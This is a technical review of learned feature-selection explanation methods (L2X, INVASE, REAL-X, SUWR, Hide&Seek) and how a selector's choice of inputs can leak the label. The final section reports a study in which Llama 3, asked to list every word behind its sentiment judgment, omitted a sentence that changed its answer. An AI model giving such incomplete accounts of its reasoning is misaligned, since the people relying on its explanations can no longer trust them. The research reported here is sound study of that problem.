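The selector should pick the debts for the second applicant, because they alone determine the outcome, and the income for the third. Always picking the income would lose 0.5 bits on average. Picking the better input for each applicant reduces the average loss to 0.25 bits, which is the advantage of selecting inputs separately for each example.

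By definition, no other choice gives a shorter expected message for any single x, so none can give a shorter average over all of them. Conversely, a selector that picks a worse set for some share of the examples has a longer average message, because it cannot do better than the optimal choice on the rest. The proof assumes that P(Y | x_S) does not depend on the selector. In practice, the choice of inputs can itself carry information about the output, a problem known as leakage.

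L2X's objective treats hidden inputs as Shapley values with conditional draws do, because P(Y | x_S) averages over examples that share the chosen values. If income and postcode are closely correlated, the selector may therefore pick postcode for a model that uses only income.

### A bound that a network can maximise

Solving the problem directly would require P(Y | x_S) for every possible set. A 400-word review has about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ sets of ten words. L2X therefore trains another network, the predictor, to estimate these probabilities. If Q(Y | x_S) stands for its estimate, then, averaging over outputs that follow P,

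E[log P(Y | x_S)] = E[log Q(Y | x_S)] + D(P‖Q)

The left side equals the mutual information up to a constant, since the entropy of Y doesn't depend on the selector. The divergence can't be negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on the left side. Statisticians call it a variational lower bound because varying Q brings it closer to the true value. For applicants with a steady income, a predictor that still put the chance of approval at 1/4 would leave a gap of 0.21 bits, the divergence calculated above.

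L2X trains both networks to maximise the bound. A better predictor brings the bound closer to the mutual information, and a better selector raises the mutual information itself. These two effects are hard to tell apart during training, so the selector may avoid an informative set of inputs because the predictor performs poorly on it.

Training a separate predictor for each set of inputs is infeasible, so L2X uses one network for all of them. The network takes an input of the usual size, with the hidden values replaced by zeros. For text, the whole embedding vector of a hidden word becomes zero. Unlike the original model, the predictor trains on these partly zeroed inputs, so it can learn to make predictions from them.

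L2X hides values by setting them to zero, so its predictor can't distinguish a hidden value from one that really is zero. In a picture that stores black as zero, keeping a black patch has the same effect on the predictor's input as hiding it. This matters for telling a handwritten 3 from an 8, because the 3 has gaps on its left side where the 8 has strokes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes how to avoid this problem by replacing hidden values with a special mask value that no real input can take.

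### Drawing inputs so that gradients can pass

Training a network requires gradients, but a choice of k inputs has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the selector's weights usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally changes it abruptly. One solution, called REINFORCE, tries random choices and makes the successful ones more likely. Its gradient estimates are noisy, and *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) states that their variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

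L2X uses the method that Jang and colleagues proposed instead. It builds on an older trick for drawing one item at random, in which item i has probability pᵢ. For each item, a program draws a number uᵢ between 0 and 1, turns it into the noise Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), using natural logarithms, and adds this to log pᵢ. The item with the largest sum wins, and the formula for the noise ensures that item i wins with probability exactly pᵢ. Gumbel-softmax then replaces the all-or-nothing winner with a softmax:

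Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The noise doesn't depend on the selector, and the rest of the formula is smooth, so gradients can pass through it to the probabilities. Lowering the temperature τ brings the result closer to a choice of a single input. For example, if three inputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and noise values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, the second input has the largest sum of log probability and noise. The three values of C are 0.35, 0.46 and 0.19 with τ = 1, and 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00 with τ = 0.1.

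A low temperature gives nearly discrete choices but makes the gradients vary more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, while Chen and colleagues kept it at 0.1 throughout.

To pick k inputs, L2X makes k independent draws from the same probabilities and keeps the largest value that each input received:

Vᵢ = max(Cᵢ¹, …, Cᵢᵏ)

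It then multiplies each input by its Vᵢ, which is close to 1 if any of the draws picked that input and close to 0 otherwise.

Independent draws can pick the same input twice. With k = 2 and the probabilities above, the predictor therefore receives only one input with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The table compares independent draws with drawing the second input from the remaining ones.

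| Inputs picked | Independent draws | Without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| first and third | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| second and third | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| only one | 0.38 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues knew that their scheme can pick fewer than k inputs, but chose it because it is easier to make smooth. The shortfall grows with k. If a selector has found the right ten words in a review and gives each a probability of one tenth, ten draws pick 6.5 different words on average, and all ten only about once in 2,800 attempts. The predictor therefore trains mostly on smaller sets than users will see.

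Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, removed the repeats. They add the noise once and take the k largest sums, which is the same as drawing without repeats. They then replace this step with a smooth approximation made of k successive softmaxes. In their example, the review is "read the book forget the movie". L2X was allowed ten words, enough to keep all six, but it left some out, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Xie and Ermon's version kept the whole review.

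### Training once, then explaining in one pass

Each training step has four parts. The program

1. takes a batch of examples, without labels, and gets the model's class probabilities for them,
2. runs the selector, draws fresh noise and computes V for each example,
3. passes the inputs, multiplied by V, to the predictor, and
4. adjusts both networks to increase Σ P(y | x) log Q(y), where the sum runs over the classes y.

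The last expression is highest when the predictor's probabilities match the model's. No gradient has to pass through the model, so L2X works with any classifier that returns probabilities, including one that isn't a neural network. Training the selector and predictor together lets the predictor adapt to patterns in the selector's choices, which also makes leakage possible in L2X and in a later method, INVASE.

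After training, only the selector is needed. It weights every input in a single forward pass, without noise, and the explanation is the k inputs with the largest weights. L2X is therefore an amortised explanation method, meaning that the computation used for training is spread over all later explanations.

The selector receives the input but not the model's output for it. If the model responds to an unusual input in an unexpected way, the selector's choice can't reflect this, and it will pick what usually matters for similar examples. LRP and Kernel SHAP, by contrast, evaluate the model on the input being explained.

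### The first tests, on artificial data

Chen and colleagues began with four artificial data sets where they knew which inputs determined the label. Each example had ten inputs drawn from normal distributions.

| Data set | What the label depends on | Relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | x₁x₂ | 2 |
| Orange skin | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4 | 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | −100 sin(2x₁) + 2 abs(x₂) + x₃ + exp(−x₄) | 4 |
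| Switch | the orange-skin formula for x₂ to x₅ or the additive formula for x₆ to x₉, depending on x₁ | 5 |

In the switch data, x₁ comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, and that distribution determines which formula applies. The other data sets have the same relevant inputs for every example, so only the switch data set tests whether a method can adapt its selection to each example.

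The L2X experiments trained a network with three hidden layers on each data set and compared how six methods ranked its inputs. Besides L2X, the methods were the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the example) and gradient × input. Gradient × input stood in for LRP, but it matches only LRP's basic rule, so the results don't cover the ε rule, the γ rule or composites.

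The measure was the median rank each method gave the relevant inputs, over 10,000 examples per data set. If four inputs are relevant, a perfect ranking has a median of 2.5. L2X did best on the additive and switch data, and tied for first with DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP on XOR. All six methods were close to perfect on the orange-skin data, the only data set where gradient × input was among the best.

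Two features of the design favoured L2X or made its wins hard to interpret. First, Chen and colleagues set k to the true number of relevant inputs, which users don't know. Second, both data sets on which L2X beat every rival contain the additive formula. Its first term has a magnitude of more than 10 in over 90% of examples, while the other three terms usually add up to less than 10, so x₁ alone decides the label for most examples. A method that ranked x₂, x₃ and x₄ low for such an example would lose marks even though its ranking was fairly accurate.

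L2X explained 10,000 examples faster than any other method tested, and it was still faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP when Chen and colleagues included its training time. With fewer examples to explain, training would take up a larger share of the total time.

### Film reviews and handwritten digits

Real data doesn't come with a list of relevant inputs, so Chen and colleagues introduced a measure called post-hoc accuracy. They kept the inputs that L2X had selected, set the rest to zero, ran the original model again and counted how often it gave the same label as before.

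L2X was used in three experiments. Two were on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, averaging 231 words each. In one, a convolutional network read up to 400 words of each review, and L2X picked ten of them. In the other, a recurrent network processed the words in each sentence, then combined the sentences to classify the review, and L2X picked a single sentence. Both models classified about 90 per cent of the test reviews correctly. In the third experiment, a small network distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7 per cent accuracy. L2X divided each picture into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and picked four of them.

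| Experiment | Inputs kept | Same label from the model | Same label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, words | 10 words | about 91% | 84.4% |
| IMDB, sentences | 1 sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

(The text of *Learning to Explain* gives 84.4 per cent instead of 84.9 for the model's agreement on sentences.)

For the last column, online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 reviews from the selected words or sentence alone. Chen and colleagues compared the average judgment for each review with the model's label. In an earlier study, people who had read entire reviews reached 83.3 per cent, slightly less than the workers who saw ten words.

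This shows that the selected words convey the model's prediction to a reader, but not that the model relied on them. If the model classified a review as positive because of an actor's name, a selector that picked "wonderful" would do better with human readers than one that picked the name. Chen and colleagues state their assumption that the key words express an attitude to the film, and they take the agreement between the two measures as partial support for it.

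The experiments on real data also lack baselines. Chen and colleagues didn't report the post-hoc accuracy of ten words chosen by Kernel SHAP or gradient × input, or of four random patches. With only two classes, a model that guessed at random would make the same prediction from the selected features as from the full input half the time.

### What is wrong with post-hoc accuracy

A more general problem is that the original model never trained on inputs with most of their values missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New copies of the network, trained on pictures altered in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the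 pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

A low post-hoc accuracy can therefore mean that the selector chose badly or that the model performs poorly on inputs with zeros filled in. Sarpong and Commey observe that many evaluations still depend on such inputs. The problem is probably milder in Chen and colleagues' experiments than on ImageNet. Their review model saw many zeros in training because reviews shorter than 400 words were padded with them, though not between words. Their digit images were already mostly black background.

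Retraining the model on the masked inputs would make them familiar, but it tests what the data contain, which can be the wrong test for an explanation of one particular model. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which four carried information about the label. They removed the other twelve first, which is the worst possible ranking. The original linear model's accuracy dropped quickly, while retrained models lost none until the twelve were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that testing without retraining made useless inputs look important. But all 16 inputs shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the twelve to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore probably did depend on the twelve, even though a retrained model could predict as well without them. With L2X, retraining also lets the new model exploit leakage.

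Post-hoc accuracy also ignores how confident the model is. In the review of six words, a fall in confidence from 0.93 to 0.52 leaves the label unchanged, so it counts as full agreement. This may be why removing the repeated draws made little difference to the scores. Xie and Ermon trained both versions. With ten words, theirs scored 91.7 per cent and L2X scored 90.7 per cent. With one sentence, the scores were 83.2 and 82.9 per cent. Selecting one sentence takes only one draw, so the small gap there must have another cause.

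### What users give up

The user has to fix k before training, and L2X then selects k inputs for every example. With k = 10, it selects ten words from each film review, which may be too many if the review just says "terrible" and too few if it weighs the film's strengths against its faults. In the loan example with k = 1, one input fully explains each rejection, but an approval depends on both inputs and the selector can show only one of them.

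A selection doesn't show whether a chosen input raised or lowered the output. The selector's weights rank the inputs, but they have no sign and don't add up to a meaningful total. L2X also makes one selection per example, not one per class, so users can't use it to learn why the model preferred one class to another.

*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) adds this missing information. Its selector gives each input a probability of being kept, and the program uses these probabilities to draw masks. For each example, another network produces a weight for every pair of input and class. Training adjusts these weights until the sums over the kept inputs reproduce the model's prediction for the masked example. The weights score every input for every class, but the method assumes that the inputs' contributions simply add up, which Chen and colleagues had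 deliberately avoided assuming.

Finally, L2X requires training the selector on data similar to the examples it will explain, and retraining it when the model changes. The selector's architecture also has to suit the task. For the review model, Chen and colleagues built a selector with one branch that processed nearby words and another that summarised the whole review.

In April 2026, *Learn to Rank*, by Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, still called trained explainers the least explored of the main families of attribution methods for images. They object that some of these methods assume that a small, separable set of inputs carries the signal, which may not be true of complex vision models. Their network ranks every pixel, so there is no k to choose. During training, the method removes pixels from an image in order of rank, or adds them to a blank image in that order, and measures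 how fast the model's probability for the class falls or rises. Sorting has no useful gradient either, so they soften it with the same Gumbel noise that L2X uses.

They use the target model itself, rather than a separate predictor, to score the rankings. This ties the explanation more closely to the model, but the training signal then comes from partly blank pictures, which the model may not have been trained on.

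## Can the choice of inputs give away the answer?

Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a model compute their XOR, so that its output Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either input alone carries no information about Y, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. If L2X may keep only one input, the predictor should therefore be right only half the time, whichever input L2X keeps.

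A selector that keeps x₁ when Y = 1 and x₂ when Y = 0 nevertheless raises the predictor's accuracy to 100 per cent.

| x₁ | x₂ | Y | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | (0, −1) |

L2X hides an input by setting it to zero, so the position of the zero leaks Y, whatever the value of the kept input. A user who sees x₁ highlighted in one case and x₂ in another learns nothing about how the model combines them.

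In this example, the objective that Chen and colleagues state differs from the one that L2X trains. The stated objective scores a selection with P(Y | x_S), the distribution of the output over all examples that share the kept values. Half of the examples with x₁ = 1 have Y = 1, so communicating Y takes 1 bit when x₁ is known. It also takes 1 bit without any inputs, so the selection provides no information. However, the predictor receives x₁ only in examples where the selector kept it. Y is 1 in all of these, so the predictor predicts Y with certainty and communicating Y takes 0 bits. The training objective therefore assigns the selection 1 bit of information when it provides none, and the supposed lower bound exceeds the quantity it should bound. The proof of the bound assumes that the outputs follow P(Y | x_S), which is no longer true if the selector's choice depends on the inputs it hides.

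### INVASE and the price of each input

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removes a different limitation of L2X, which selects the same number of inputs for every example. Its selector gives each input a probability of being kept and decides on each independently. Training minimises the predictor's error plus λ times the number of inputs kept, so the selector can keep two inputs for one example and six for another.

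Instead of smoothing these all-or-nothing choices as L2X does, INVASE uses an actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, in which one network tries out actions and another judges them. In each training step,

1. the selector (the actor) draws a mask at random from its probabilities,
2. the predictor (the critic) predicts the output from the kept inputs,
3. a third network, called the baseline network, predicts the output from all the inputs, and
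4. the program makes the drawn mask more likely if the predictor did well compared with the baseline network while using few inputs, and less likely otherwise.

The comparison with the baseline network makes the gradient estimates less noisy but doesn't change which selector is best.

The penalty on each selected input adds to the incentive for leakage. In the XOR example, the intended solution keeps both inputs and incurs a penalty of 2λ. A selector that keeps x₁ when Y = 1 and nothing when Y = 0 gives the predictor the same accuracy with an average penalty of λ/2, so it scores better on the training objective for any positive λ.

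### Two failures at the optimum

Jethani and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for methods that train the selector and predictor together and penalise every kept input. If the inputs fully determine the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution keeps at most one input per example. This is because d inputs allow d + 1 different masks that keep one input or none, which is enough to give each class its own mask. For example, a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit has 785 such masks, and there are only ten digits.

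The choice of inputs can give away the answer even when the outputs are uncertain. The selector then needs a separate mask for each probability distribution it has to convey, and a 784-pixel picture has 307,721 masks that select at most two pixels. The predictor can map these masks to quite precise probabilities without using any pixel values.

The other failure is that a selector can leave out inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep the relevant image and leave out troponin, even though the choice of image depends on it, because the predictor can infer the blood result from the type of image it receives.

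Their proof requires the branches to use different sets of inputs. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extended it to any input that matters only through the range it falls in, called a switch feature. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature reaches 25 °C. The selector can hide the temperature on all warm days, and the predictor can learn that a hidden temperature means sales. In general, a selector can hide a switch feature at least as often as its most common range occurs without losing accuracy. If the switch is positive half the time, the selector can hide it in at least 50 per cent of examples. The theorem shows only that such a solution exists and scores better than the intended one. Training may fail to find it, or may find one that hides the switch even more often.

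### Training the predictor separately

To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate network for evaluating selections. They train it to predict the output from a random subset of each example's inputs, hiding each input independently with probability 1/2. Because the mask doesn't depend on the example, it contains no information that the network could learn to use. Its predictions are therefore best when they estimate P(Y | x_S), the distribution in L2X's stated objective. If a selection works well with its own predictor but badly with EVAL-X, the difference probably comes from leakage.

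Their remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and then trains a selector for that predictor. The two can also train at the same time, as long as the predictor trains only on random masks. In the XOR example, this predictor gives Y = 1 a probability of one half whenever it receives a single input, so the code in the mask doesn't improve its prediction. Keeping both inputs adds a penalty of 2λ, while keeping neither gives a prediction loss of 1 bit, so the selector keeps both if λ is below half a bit.

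Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. BASE-X, a control in the table, uses REAL-X's penalty and gradient estimates but trains both networks together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

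A network given the whole picture reached 97.8 per cent accuracy. L2X came close with one pixel per picture, but EVAL-X, given the same pixel, did barely better than guessing among ten digits.

For each method, the comparison used the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5 per cent of the full network's accuracy. This made L2X look worse, because leakage allows high accuracy with very few pixels, so the rule favours settings that leak. L2X could have kept up to 200 pixels, and its selections might then have been more informative. The result shows how severe leakage can be, but not how much to expect at every k.

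EVAL-X is also less reliable for very small selections. Random masks keep 392 of the 784 pixels on average and almost never fewer than 300, so the network is trained on practically no examples that show only a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 inputs, where they could train a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X agreed closely with these networks, but 784 pixels have far too many subsets for such a check.

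In the artificial data, the sign of the eleventh input determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this input in every example of all three data sets. L2X selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of examples, INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent and BASE-X in 25 to 35 per cent. Since BASE-X differs from REAL-X only in how its predictor learns, the gap between them is strong evidence that joint training causes the omission. However, REAL-X also selected a larger share of irrelevant inputs, up to 11 per cent of its selections compared with at most 3 per cent for INVASE.

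Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. They judged whether the selected patches gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. This ranking measures usefulness to a doctor, not faithfulness, but it is independent of EVAL-X, where REAL-X has an advantage because its selector was trained against the same kind of predictor.

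These experiments used the true labels, so they explain patterns in the data. To explain a model, one replaces the labels with the model's outputs, as L2X does, and the same failures can occur.

REAL-X's main drawback is that one predictor has to handle every possible subset of the inputs. The random masks used in training keep half the inputs on average, but its explanations are meant to keep far fewer. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, found that REAL-X predicted less accurately on MNIST than a method that keeps the same pixels for every image. They suspected that overfitting and the random masks were the cause. Ellinson and colleagues also attribute REAL-X's weaker predictions to small selections that were rare in its predictor's training.

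### A selection can leak even if the predictor ignores the mask

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but its selector still sees all the inputs. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) show why this matters with a small example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Three inputs a, b and c are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector may keep only one input.

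Suppose the selector keeps a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who also knows how the selector works can infer from the mask that c = 1 and raise the probability to 0.9.

EVAL-X assigns a probability of only 0.7 to the label that matches the kept value, but this selection still gets the best score. The kept value matches the label in 90 per cent of examples, so encoding the label takes 0.64 bits on average. Always keeping a takes 0.88 bits, and always keeping c takes 1 bit, because c by itself does not predict the label. Selecting the input with the best EVAL-X score therefore leads to leakage whenever the limit on inputs is too tight to include c as well.

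Puli and colleagues found this leak in REAL-X when they let it select only one input. In artificial data, its choice matched the leaking selection in at least 80 per cent of examples. They also built pictures from four patches. A colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal on the right set the label "cat" or "dog". REAL-X kept the relevant animal in every picture and never kept the colour.

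Oosterhuis and colleagues reached the same conclusion in another way. They used ten binary inputs, which have only 1,024 combinations, and computed the lowest prediction error that any selector could achieve without leakage for a given average number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below this limit, so all four leaked. TabNet, which selects inputs and predicts within a single network, predicted the label perfectly from two inputs, although the formula for the label used all ten.

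### What exactly counts as leakage?

Puli and colleagues call a selection *encoding* if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(Y | x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ P(Y | x_S)

When the selector keeps x₁ in the XOR example, the left side for Y = 1 is 1 and the right side is 1/2. In the example with a, b and c, the two sides are 0.9 and 0.7. A selection that always keeps the same inputs can't be encoding, because the choice gives no information about the example.

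Oosterhuis and colleagues use an equivalent condition to define *label leakage*. They define *feature leakage* in the same way, with the hidden inputs in place of Y. They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if its probability of choosing a set of inputs depends only on the values of those inputs.

By this standard, even a perfect solution to L2X's stated objective can leak. For the loan model from the previous section with k = 1, the best selection shows the debts of a rejected applicant who has a steady income. For an approved applicant, the two inputs are equally good, so suppose the selector shows the income. A steady income then appears only in explanations of approvals. Anyone who knows how the selector behaves can tell that an applicant shown with a steady income was approved, although half the applicants with a steady income are rejected. Training the predictor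 separately would not prevent this, because the selector's choice of input reveals the decision.

A selector that always shows exactly one input cannot avoid the problem and still adapt to the applicant. Let p₁ and p₀ be its probabilities of showing the income when it is steady and when it is not. Let q₁ and q₀ be its probabilities of showing the debts when there are some and when there are none. Without leakage, each probability may depend only on the input shown. The two probabilities for each of the four types of applicant have to add up to 1:

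p₁ + q₀ = 1,  p₁ + q₁ = 1,  p₀ + q₀ = 1,  p₀ + q₁ = 1

The first two equations give q₀ = q₁, and the first and third give p₁ = p₀. The selector therefore has to ignore the applicant. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved this for any number of inputs, provided all combinations of their values can occur. Under that condition, choosing a single input separately for each example, as L2X does with k = 1, always involves some leakage.

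Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant may be satisfied to learn that a missing income was enough for the rejection, even if the selector used other inputs to choose it. Someone who wants to know everything that influenced the explanation needs the stricter condition.

### Revealing inputs one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues satisfy the stricter condition with *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR). It starts with all inputs hidden and repeats two steps:

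1. Decide whether to stop, based only on the values revealed so far.
2. If not, choose one or more further inputs to reveal, again based only on those values.

SUWR can't hide an input again after revealing it. Inputs still hidden at the end therefore never influenced any decision, so the mask contains no information about them beyond what the revealed values provide.

For the loan model, SUWR could reveal the income first. If there is no steady income, rejection is certain and it stops. Otherwise it also reveals the debts. This procedure predicts every decision correctly with an average of 1.5 inputs. For a rejected applicant with a steady income, it reveals both inputs even though the debts alone would have been enough, but SUWR could only have determined that by revealing the debts first. For XOR, it always has to reveal both inputs.

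SUWR has to make its first choice before seeing any values. It can also need many steps. Revealing one pixel at a time would take up to 784 runs of the selector for a small image, so Oosterhuis and colleagues used patches of nine pixels for pictures of clothing. The selected patches were often enough for a correct prediction. SUWR recognised one pair of trousers from two patches, and it needed fewer patches than REAL-X for the same accuracy.

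On an artificial data set with a switch, SUWR kept the switch in every example and found 98 per cent of the relevant inputs. Of the inputs it kept, 20 per cent were irrelevant, compared with 42 per cent for REAL-X and 10 per cent for INVASE. However, INVASE kept the switch in only 56 per cent of examples.

SUWR's guarantee applies to its own predictor, which receives only the revealed inputs. If SUWR trains on another model's outputs, it finds inputs from which its predictor can reproduce them. The other model used all the inputs, possibly in a different way.

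### Replacing hidden inputs with random draws

Ellinson and colleagues still trained the selector and predictor jointly but made the mask harder to recognise. Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces a hidden value with one drawn at random from other examples instead of with zero. In the ice-cream example, the predictor would receive an ordinary temperature from another day in place of the hidden one, so it could no longer use the fact that the temperature was hidden as a signal for warm weather.

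The selector gives each input a number mⱼ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

where x̂ⱼ is the random draw. With mⱼ = 0.7, for example, the predictor receives 70 per cent of the true value plus 30 per cent of the random one. This formula is smooth, so ordinary gradients can train both networks without INVASE's trial and error. After training, inputs with mⱼ above 0.5 count as selected.

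A penalty proportional to the average of the mⱼ keeps the selections small. If the penalty is too strong at the start of training, the selector may hide useful inputs before the predictor has learned to use them. Ellinson and colleagues therefore increase the penalty's weight with the square of the training time. On their artificial data, the selector then found 98 per cent of the relevant inputs on average, compared with 78 per cent when the weight grew linearly.

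They argue that leakage would be impossible if masks were all-or-nothing and the replacement values were drawn from their conditional distribution given the kept values. The predictor's input would then have the same distribution as real data, so the replaced values could not be identified. But their proof treats the set of kept inputs as fixed, while the selector chooses that set based on the data.

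XOR shows that random replacement can still leak the answer. Suppose the selector keeps whichever input equals 1 when Y = 1, and keeps x₁ when Y = 0. A random 1 or −1 replaces the other input. Because the inputs are independent, this is also a correct draw from the conditional distribution. The predictor now receives (−1, −1) only if Y = 0, since the selector always keeps a 1 when Y = 1. It receives (1, 1) twice as often when Y = 1 as when Y = 0. With these differences, the predictor can reach 62.5 per cent accuracy instead of 50. This is considerably less leakage than with zeros, which allowed 100 per cent. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for knockoffs, another kind of replacement they tested.

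In practice, Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently of the kept values, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. If inputs are correlated, a replacement may not fit the rest of the example, and the predictor could learn to detect this. Partly kept inputs provide another clue. For example, mixing a standard normal input half and half with an independent draw reduces its variance from 1 to 0.5. Experiments are needed to determine whether the networks use such clues.

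### How the methods compared in 2026

Ellinson and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 artificial examples with 11 inputs and tested it on another 10,000. In the table, the first number is the percentage of relevant inputs that the method found, and the second is the percentage of its selected inputs that were irrelevant. Both are medians over 20 runs.

| What determines the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | L2X |
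|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 30 / 70 |
| Sum of four squares | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 75 / 25 |
| Additive formula | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 43 / 57 |
| Switch between product and squares | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 44 / 65 |
| Switch between product and additive formula | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 53 / 57 |
| Switch between squares and additive formula | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 53 / 47 |

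The next table shows how often each method identified the switch as important in the last three data sets, and how long it took to train and explain 10,000 examples.

| Method | Switch found | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |

INVASE's result is close to the 50 per cent expected in theory from a selector that omits the switch whenever it has one particular sign. Its other selections were nearly perfect. When Ellinson and colleagues added the missing switches by hand, the share of relevant inputs found rose to at least 99.8 per cent in all three data sets. Leakage therefore explains almost all of INVASE's omissions in these data sets.

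The same explanation doesn't work for L2X, because it also did poorly on the first three data sets, which have no switch. On the first switch data set, it did no better than chance. Picking five of the 11 inputs at random would find 45 per cent of the relevant ones, and 64 per cent of the selected inputs would be irrelevant. L2X's 58 per cent for the switch is therefore weak evidence of leakage.

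In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that L2X was among the best methods on similar formulas. The amount of training data seems to be one reason for the difference. With a million training examples, L2X found 100, 100 and 85 per cent of the relevant inputs in the three data sets without a switch. The implementation probably matters too, because Jethani and colleagues and Oosterhuis and colleagues both trained L2X on 10,000 examples of the first switch data set and found 79 per cent of the relevant inputs. Ellinson and colleagues also noticed that the additive formula contains sin(0.2x₁) in L2X's published code but sin(2x₁) in its paper.

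The run times depend partly on the settings. INVASE trained for 10,000 passes through the data and Hide&Seek for 500, and INVASE's networks had about 30 times as many parameters. REAL-X also trained for 500 passes, so its run time differs from Hide&Seek's for other reasons, such as its larger networks and more complicated gradient estimates.

Correlated inputs are the harder test for Hide&Seek. Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of inputs the same correlation and varied it from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek still found the switch in at least 99.4 per cent of examples. In one run with a correlation of 0.1, INVASE found it in only 6 per cent, so a selector can hide a switch in far more than half of examples.

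They also used the records of 30,000 credit card holders, whose bills and payments in successive months are highly correlated. They generated artificial labels from these inputs, with age as the switch in three tests. In those tests, Hide&Seek found 87 to 96 per cent of the relevant inputs, compared with 58 to 80 per cent for INVASE and 48 to 79 per cent for REAL-X. However, 28 to 39 per cent of the inputs Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant. In the test with four squared inputs and no switch, INVASE selected exactly the right inputs, while Hide&Seek found only 67 per cent of them.

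Hide&Seek also lost much of its advantage when 89 irrelevant inputs brought the total to 100. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant inputs found with the share of selected inputs that are relevant, fell to between 66 and 77 per cent in the switch tests. In one of these tests, Hide&Seek scored 70 per cent and INVASE scored 84. Averaging ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90 per cent of the inputs, raised Hide&Seek's score in that test to 75.

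### Leakage without a trained selector

Explanations can leak the answer even if no network was trained to produce them. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list all the words it had based its judgment on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the two adjectives.

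In over 70 per cent of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence. When the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", it selected "hollow", and when the second sentence swapped them, it selected "resplendent". The second sentence therefore affected the selection, but a reader couldn't tell this from the explanation. Troponin was left out in the same way, and here the omission occurred even though Llama 3 had been told to list every relevant word.

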